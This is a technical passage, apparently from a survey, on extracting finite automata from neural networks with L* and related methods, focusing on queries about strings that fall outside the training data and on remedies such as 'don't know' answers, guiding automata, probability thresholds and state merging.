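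"(How) Do Language Models Track State?" found no evidence that models trained to track a sequence of reorderings go through the automaton's states one at a time. Some models combined neighbouring reorderings in pairs, then pairs of pairs. Each layer doubled the length of the stretch it had summarised, so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used a similar pairing method for the rest. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples could produce different mechanisms.

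On sequences that both kinds of model get right, L* would build the same automaton for both, and its one-symbol transitions would not describe how either kind computes. Longer sequences can distinguish them. Both kinds were perfect up to about the training length and then failed sharply, but the models that used the odd-or-even shortcut still got odd or even right at lengths where they no longer got the exact order right. The other models lost both at the same length and generalised better overall. This is the strongest case for unfamiliar queries, because the errors on unfamiliar lengths reflected a difference in mechanism that Li and colleagues had confirmed by examining the models' internals. They caution, however, that their internal signatures are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be using a given algorithm.

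A transformer can come much closer to an automaton if it writes down each state as it goes. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this on three tasks with 60 states each. Using patching, they found that the units in the late layers mattered most, and they could assign 90% of the units in the last layer to particular states. Inputs that lead to the same state activated almost identical sets of units, while inputs that lead to different states activated almost disjoint sets.

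Zhang and colleagues intervened on the states the model had written. When they put a wrong state immediately before the next step, accuracy on that step fell to 1.7%, while errors in earlier states had almost no effect. A network that follows the automaton from the last written state would behave this way, but guessing among 60 states would also give 1.7% accuracy. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often the model gave the state that follows from the wrong state.

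Zhang and colleagues tested a transformer on two kinds of unfamiliar string. When each training sequence used symbols from only one subset of the alphabet, the transformer still had perfect accuracy on sequences that mixed the subsets. It did much worse on longer strings. After training on strings of up to 20 symbols, its accuracy was 99% at length 20, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and zero at 30, while an LSTM stayed perfect throughout. Several internal tests indicate that the transformer contains an automaton, but that automaton holds only for a limited range of lengths.

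Neither of these state-tracking studies tested anything like the Dead state of (ab)*. In their tasks every symbol permutes the states, so later symbols can always undo the effect of earlier ones, and any sequence of symbols could have appeared in training unless the researchers withheld it. Most of the unfamiliar strings that L* queries for (ab)* or email addresses already contain an error that no later symbols can fix.

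## How can queries be limited to strings the training data covers?

An acceptor can only output accept or reject, but a program between it and L* can check each string first. If a string lies outside the training support, the program can return "don't know", return a fixed answer, or pass on the network's answer with a note of where it came from. Researchers can also build the automaton from recorded runs of the network, so that L* chooses no strings.

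### Answering "don't know"

Learners that accept "don't know" as well as yes or no existed before anyone extracted automata from modern neural networks. *Learning Minimal Deterministic Automata from Inexperienced Teachers*, a survey of such learners, lists reasons a teacher may fail to answer: part of the object has no specification, nobody can observe it, or the answer takes too much effort to find. Training likewise doesn't specify a network's answers on unfamiliar strings.

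Angluin and colleagues define a limited membership query. The teacher answers it either correctly or with "I don't know", and always gives the same answer for the same string. In the strict version, the final automaton must classify every string correctly. In the nonstrict version, it may classify the strings that get "I don't know" in any way, and the teacher never uses one of them as a counterexample.

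Finite automata remain learnable when queries are limited this way. The learner can record "reject" for every unanswered string. At worst this adds false answers, which LearnAnyway can correct. But the running time may grow with the table-size of the unanswered strings, so the guarantee holds only if finitely many strings go unanswered. If the training data covers only the prefixes of ababab…, 57 of the 63 strings of up to five symbols go unanswered. Their table-size is 300, and it more than doubles each time the maximum length grows by one symbol.

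Missing answers do less harm when they are missing at random. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim study a teacher that tosses a biased coin once for each example to decide whether it will ever answer. Their learner can still identify monotone DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs, with no negation) when half the answers are missing, because it can ask about neighbouring examples instead. *How Many Missing Answers can be Tolerated by Query Learners?* gives two other classes that a learner can no longer identify in polynomial time when the answers are even slightly incomplete. With a network, the gaps are far from random. If no string in the support starts with b, every continuation of b also lies outside it, so asking about longer strings can't fill the gap.

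Frazier, Goldman and colleagues (1994), in *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher*, ask the learner to reproduce the teacher's "I don't know" answers too. The teacher cannot say "I don't know" about a string if its other answers imply the correct one. Several automata can represent what such a teacher knows. If they all agree on a string, the teacher gives that answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Angluin and colleagues report an efficient learner for finite automata in this model when a constant number of automata is enough to represent the teacher's knowledge.

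When the training strings are the prefixes of ababab…, two automata are enough to show which answers the training data determines. One accepts only (ab)*, and the other rejects only the odd-length prefixes, so they agree on every training string and disagree on all others. A single automaton can show the same thing if its states can mean "accept", "reject" or "don't know". It has the same six transitions as the (ab)* automaton, but its third state means "don't know" instead of "reject".

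The set of automata the learner considers affects what the answers on the support imply. If the learner allows any number of states, the answers imply nothing about bb. If it allows only two, they imply that bb is accepted. The first b either stays in the start state or leads to the state for a. If it stays, the second b stays too. Otherwise, the second b leads back to the start state, as the training strings require. Either way, bb ends in the start state, which is accepting. This conclusion depends on the size limit, and it is wrong for (ab)*.

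### The smallest automaton that fits the known answers

Most later learners search for an automaton, preferably the one with the fewest states, that accepts every string known to be accepted and rejects every string known to be rejected. They don't reproduce the gaps. They replace the equivalence query with a validity query, which checks only whether the proposed automaton separates the known accepted strings from the known rejected ones.

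Suppose a learner of this kind runs on the (ab)* example. It learns that ε and ab are accepted and a is rejected, and it gets no answer on b and aa. The smallest automaton that fits these answers has two states. The answers don't determine where b leads from the start state or where a leads from the other state, so the same four automata fit as in the original run. All four are right on every prefix of ababab…, so the validity query confirms whichever one the learner proposes. The learner never proposes an automaton for (ab)*, because that would need three states.

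In ordinary extraction, the network's answers on b and aa determine which of the four automata is extracted. Here the choice depends on the order in which a search program tries them, which gives no information about the network or the task. An accurate result would list all four automata or draw only the two transitions they share.

Finding the smallest automaton is hard because a row with a blank can match two rows that don't match each other. For example, (accept, blank) matches both (accept, accept) and (accept, reject). In a full table, equality sorts the rows into groups in exactly one way. With blanks, the learner has to choose a group for such a row, and that choice constrains others, because rows in the same group must also lead to matching rows after each symbol. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, note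 that deciding whether a separating automaton with $k$ states exists is NP-hard even when both sets are regular languages.

Grinchtein and Leucker (2006), in *Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers*, collect answers as L* does, then pass the table, with blanks where answers are missing, to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. If there are no blanks, their method is as efficient as L*. Moeller, Wiener and colleagues (2023), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher*, also use a solver to fill in missing answers.

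The algorithm of Laumen and colleagues stores the answers in a tree with one node for each string and each of its prefixes. Two nodes are "apart" if the same continuation gave accept from one and reject from the other. If $k$ nodes are all apart from each other, the automaton needs at least $k$ states. The learner uses a solver to check whether any automaton with $n$ states fits the tree. If one does, the learner makes a validity query, and a counterexample adds new strings to the tree. The learner raises $n$ by one if no automaton fits, and also raises $n$ whenever it finds more than $n$ nodes that are all apart. In both cases no automaton of the smaller size can fit the answers, so the final one is as small as possible.

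In their example, the known accepts are the strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, and the known rejects are the strings of odd length. The teacher gives no answer on ab. Two automata with two states then fit the answers so far, and the solver happens to propose the wrong one. The counterexample bb corrects it, and the learner ends with the automaton for all strings of even length. This automaton has two states, while one that accepts only the known accepts would need four. However, it also accepts ab, which has no label.

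Laumen and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,900 problems from random automata with 4 to 23 states. It solved 1,805 within 200 seconds each, while the algorithm of Moeller and colleagues solved 1,073. Of the 95 problems with 23 states, the two algorithms solved 54 and 4 respectively. The solver took over 95% of the running time on most problems. Laumen and colleagues have no polynomial limit on the number of queries, and it is an open problem whether any learner can achieve one with these two kinds of query. The algorithm in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* does not guarantee the smallest automaton, but it needs only one table and one call to a solver for each proposal.

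An earlier solver that received all the labelled strings at the start solved every problem of up to 21 states. Laumen and colleagues consider that an easier problem, but a training sample is also a list of labelled strings available at the start. If a network fits its training sample perfectly and the learner asks only about strings in the sample, the answers are the training labels, so the learner does not need the network. The network adds information only on familiar strings outside the sample. There are many of these in the even-a example, but none for the prefixes of ababab… up to the longest training string.

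Leaving strings unanswered can also make an automaton much easier to read. *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) uses automata to explain software failures to developers. In one example, an online shop crashes when a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. An automaton that accepts exactly the crashing tests also has to encode the rules for sessions, logins and checkouts, and Laumen and colleagues put its size at 20 states. If impossible sequences of actions count as "don't care", the automaton needs to describe only the two additions and the removal. This loses nothing, because no customer can perform those sequences. Malformed addresses can't be ignored in the same way for an email network, because anyone can type one.

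### Keeping queries inside a domain

A guiding automaton describes the valid inputs. When L* queries a string that this automaton excludes, the program between L* and the network returns "reject" without running the network.

If the guide allows only prefixes of ababab…, 3 of the 14 strings in the original (ab)* run reach the network, and the guide alone supplies the counterexample bb. L* then returns the correct three-state automaton for all three one-neuron networks, although none of them computes (ab)*. The guide alone determines the Dead state and four of the six transitions. Automatically rejecting unbalanced brackets had the same effect in da Silva and Yovine's experiment.

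The extracted automaton describes the strings that the network accepts and the guide allows, so a reader who forgets the guide will credit the network with rules it never learned. The guide can also enlarge the automaton, which may need up to $ng$ states if the network's own automaton has $n$ and the guide has $g$. Treating the strings the guide excludes as unanswered avoids this growth, but the automaton's behaviour on them is then arbitrary. Drawing the guide as a separate diagram shows which rules came from the guide and which came from the network.

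Someone also has to write the guide. An obvious guide for the email network would require exactly one @ in every address. L* would then run faster, but it would never query 25.net, the malformed address that exposed the network's mistake.

### Turning probabilities into accept and reject

A language model supplies a domain of its own, because it gives a probability to every possible next symbol. Weiss and colleagues turn such a model into an acceptor with a threshold $t$. The acceptor accepts $w_1 \dots w_n$ if

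$$P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) \ge t \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{end} \mid w_1 \dots w_n) \ge t.$$

If a symbol falls below the threshold, the acceptor enters an extra rejecting state that it can never leave, and the model reads no further.

The threshold applies to each symbol, not to the whole string. A 1% threshold on whole strings would always give a finite language, because the probabilities of all strings add up to at most one, so at most 100 strings can reach 1%.

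Suppose a model trained only on ε, ab, abab and so on makes these predictions after every correct prefix:

| Prefix read so far | a next | b next | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even length | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Odd length | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The threshold then decides which language the acceptor has:

| Threshold | Language |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Empty, because no string may end |
| 0.1 | (ab)* |
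| 0.015 | (ab)*, and possibly strings containing aa, depending on the predictions after aa |
| 0.005 | Also a, aba and so on, and possibly many others |

At a threshold of 0.1, the acceptor rejects all 11 unfamiliar strings from the original run using only the model's predictions after ε, a and ab. For example, it rejects bbab at the first b. All three prefixes occur in the training text, so the model never has to process an unfamiliar prefix. At 0.015 it does, and the answers again depend on predictions that training did not determine.

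A model can give useful rejections without ever seeing a rejected string because its next-symbol probabilities add up to one, so training that raises the probability of a after ε also lowers that of b. The acceptor treats any symbol that never followed a prefix in the training text as forbidden after that prefix. This is correct if the text includes every kind of valid string. But if the intended language is all strings of even length and the text contains only ab, abab and so on, the acceptor wrongly rejects aa.

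A good threshold also depends on how many continuations are valid. If the 26 letters that can start an email address are equally common, each has a probability of about 0.038, so a threshold of 0.1 rejects every address and one of 0.01 lets them through. Weiss and colleagues used 0.1 for $a^nb^n$ and 0.01 for three kinds of brackets with neutral symbols. In the bracket language, seven continuations are valid after every correct prefix, counting the end of the string. If they were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.14, and a slightly uneven distribution could put some below 0.1.

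Two errors in the bracket experiment show the limits of this approach. The 26-state automaton rejected the empty string, which belongs to the language. The training strings had 1 to 100 symbols, so none were empty, and the acceptor reproduced that gap. The automaton also accepted [([a]]), so the model gave at least 1% probability to a closing square bracket after the valid prefix [([a], where a round one has to come first. The model therefore made this mistake before it had read anything invalid.

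### Automata with probabilities on their transitions

A threshold discards most of what a language model predicts. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019), by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, adapts L* to keep the probabilities. Each cell of the table holds the probability that the model gives to the last symbol of the suffix after reading the prefix and the rest of the suffix. Each transition in the finished automaton is labelled with a probability. In the toy model above, the b transition from the start state would be labelled 0.01, so a reader could see that the model rarely predicts b there. The (ab)* diagram doesn't show this.

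A network's probabilities almost never match exactly, so the algorithm treats two rows as equal if they differ by less than a tolerance. This creates the same difficulty as blanks do. With a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 0.94 matches both 0.90 and 0.98, which don't match each other. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues avoid this by sorting the probabilities into fixed intervals, so each prefix falls into exactly one group. However, two almost identical values on either side of a boundary then end up in different groups. *An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) instead learns the weights exactly, which is suitable when the teacher is a weighted automaton. With a network as the teacher, tiny differences between prefixes could keep creating new states indefinitely.

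Using next-symbol probabilities doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar prefixes. After reading b, the toy model still outputs next-symbol probabilities that add up to one, and they don't reflect that b itself had a probability of only 0.01. A table of these conditional probabilities therefore gives the prefix b as much space as the prefix a. To correct for this, a learner can multiply the probabilities along each prefix and ignore prefixes whose product falls below some limit. A string with three steps of probability 0.01, for example, would have a total probability of at most one in a million.

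Mayr, Yovine and colleagues have also studied language models whose output is constrained by a guiding automaton, for example to a fixed format. The automaton gives every forbidden symbol a probability of zero. Predictions after an impossible prefix have no meaning, so their definition of equivalent prefixes has to allow for these zeros.

### Building the automaton from recorded runs

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, do without L*'s queries altogether. Their method has four steps:

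1. Draw a small set of strings and run the network on them, recording the answer and the hidden state after every prefix.
2. Build a tree with one state for each prefix. This automaton memorises the strings and accepts nothing else.
3. Merge two states if the network gave both the same answer and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99 in most experiments). Merging creates loops, so the automaton can now accept longer strings.
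4. Minimise the result.

When tanh units saturate, every entry of the hidden state is close to 1 or −1. Merrill and Tsilivis used 100 units, so two such states that differ in one unit have a similarity of 0.98. A similarity limit of 0.99 therefore merges only states that agree in every unit.

They trained networks on the seven Tomita languages and extracted an automaton from each using 300 strings of ten symbols. The method always found the correct automaton for the first six languages, and found it in three of five runs for the seventh, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. On (ab)*, a similarity limit of 0.5 merged too many states, and the resulting automaton accepted only the empty string. A limit of 0.99 gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which minimisation removed. Further training also made extraction easier after the network was already perfect. For the sixth language,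 extraction needed far fewer strings after 20 passes through the data than after 2.

These strings were familiar to the networks, though they were not the training strings. The networks had trained on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols with a label after every prefix, and half of the strings were random, so any shorter string could have appeared as a prefix. The method works just as well on the training strings themselves, and then it uses only strings that the training data covers.

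The tree built from the prefixes of ababab… is a single chain. All three one-neuron networks have positive hidden states after ε, ab and abab and negative ones after a and aba, so the method merges the chain into two states and defines only two of their four transitions. Merrill and Tsilivis count a string that needs an undefined transition as rejected. The extracted automaton therefore accepts exactly (ab)* for all three networks, although the networks accept different languages.

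The main weakness of the approach is that recorded runs can't show that the networks differ on b, and they wouldn't have led Weiss and colleagues to aca11 or any other surprise found by search. The method suits someone who wants the rule behind the familiar strings, but not someone checking a network for errors, who needs the queries it leaves out.

### Marking where each part of the automaton comes from

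Another option is to let L* query any string, and to record afterward which parts of the extracted automaton are based on familiar strings. The simplest way is to run the training strings through the automaton, count how often they use each transition, and draw the unused transitions with dashed lines.

The number of used transitions can be misleading on its own. The 41-state automaton for the even-a network has 82 transitions, and strings from the training procedure use 78 of them, all except the four that leave the states reached after twenty symbols. The automaton therefore looks almost completely supported, but it has 41 states only because the network accepts every string of more than twenty symbols.

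We therefore also need to know why L* kept two states apart. For each pair of states, we can look for a continuation that gives different answers and produces only familiar strings from both. The two records look like this:

| Automaton | Transitions that training strings use | Distinctions that familiar strings support |
|---|---|---|
| (ab)*, 3 states | 2 of 6 | Start from Open |
| Even-a network, 41 states | 78 of 82 | Strings with an even number of a's from strings with an odd number |

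In the larger automaton, no familiar string separates two states with the same parity. Merging each such pair leaves the two-state automaton for the target language. In general, though, states that familiar strings don't separate can be merged in several ways, and finding the smallest resulting automaton is the NP-hard problem described earlier.

Fidelity needs the same treatment. If a share $q$ of the test strings is unfamiliar, the overall figure is

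$$F = (1-q)\,F_{\text{in}} + q\,F_{\text{out}},$$

where $F_{\text{in}}$ and $F_{\text{out}}$ are the fidelity on familiar and unfamiliar strings. The two-state automaton for the even-a network has an $F_{\text{in}}$ of 100% and an $F_{\text{out}}$ of 50% on random strings of thirty symbols. A test with 10% such strings would report 95%, which suggests a few scattered errors instead of a complete failure on one kind of string. The 134-state email automaton fails in the opposite way, on the training strings.

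The natural distribution for $F_{\text{in}}$ is the one the training procedure samples from, but $F_{\text{out}}$ has no natural distribution, so it is better to report several figures for it, for example on longer strings, on training strings with one symbol changed, and on short random strings. The test should leave out strings that L* has already queried, because the automaton matches the network on those by construction.

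Marking keeps every unexpected answer, but it doesn't make the extraction easier. L* still spends time querying unfamiliar strings, and on a network like the email one, it may run out of time before it produces a useful automaton to mark.

### Deciding that a string is unfamiliar

Every remedy so far needs a test for whether a string is familiar. If the procedure that generated the training strings is known, the test can be exact. For the email network, 25.net passes such a test even though it looks wrong, because the procedure could have produced it.

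Often only a sample of the training data is available. One simple test checks whether every pair of neighbouring symbols in a string, including a marker for the start, occurs somewhere in the sample. This works perfectly for the prefixes of ababab…, rejecting b because no training string starts with b, and aa because no a follows another. It doesn't work for the even-a network, because a string of thirty symbols contains no new pairs. The test would also have to check length, and if the researchers had excluded bbb, it would have to check triples. Each version builds in an assumption about which kind of novelty matters. A classifier trained to tell training strings from queried ones, like the one Kang and colleagues used to measure distance from the training data, requires fewer assumptions, but it gives only a score, so someone still has to choose the cut-off.

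Another test is to record the hidden states that training strings produce and flag any string that ends far from all of them. This test misses b in the one-neuron network with $w=2$ and $u=0$, because b ends at 0.964, exactly where ab ends. Comparing each step, meaning the hidden state together with the next symbol, works better. In training, the network never reads b while its hidden state is positive, so the first step of b is unfamiliar.

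Testing the steps also shows how much of a string is unfamiliar. For bab, this network takes one unfamiliar step and then two that it also takes on training strings. In the network with $w=1$ and $u=-2$, all three steps are unfamiliar, because the hidden state goes to −0.762, 0.480 and 0.040, none of which occurs on a training string.

If no training data is available, text generated by a language model can replace it, because that text resembles what the model was trained on. If the network is an acceptor, someone has to describe the valid inputs by hand, because an acceptor generates no text and its confidence is a poor guide to which strings the training data covered. For example, the network with $w=2$ is as far from the boundary on b as on ab.

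The cut-off in any such test affects which errors can be found. A test based on how often similar strings occur in the sample would probably classify 25.net as unfamiliar and exclude the network's answer, which is evidence that the network accepts addresses without an @.
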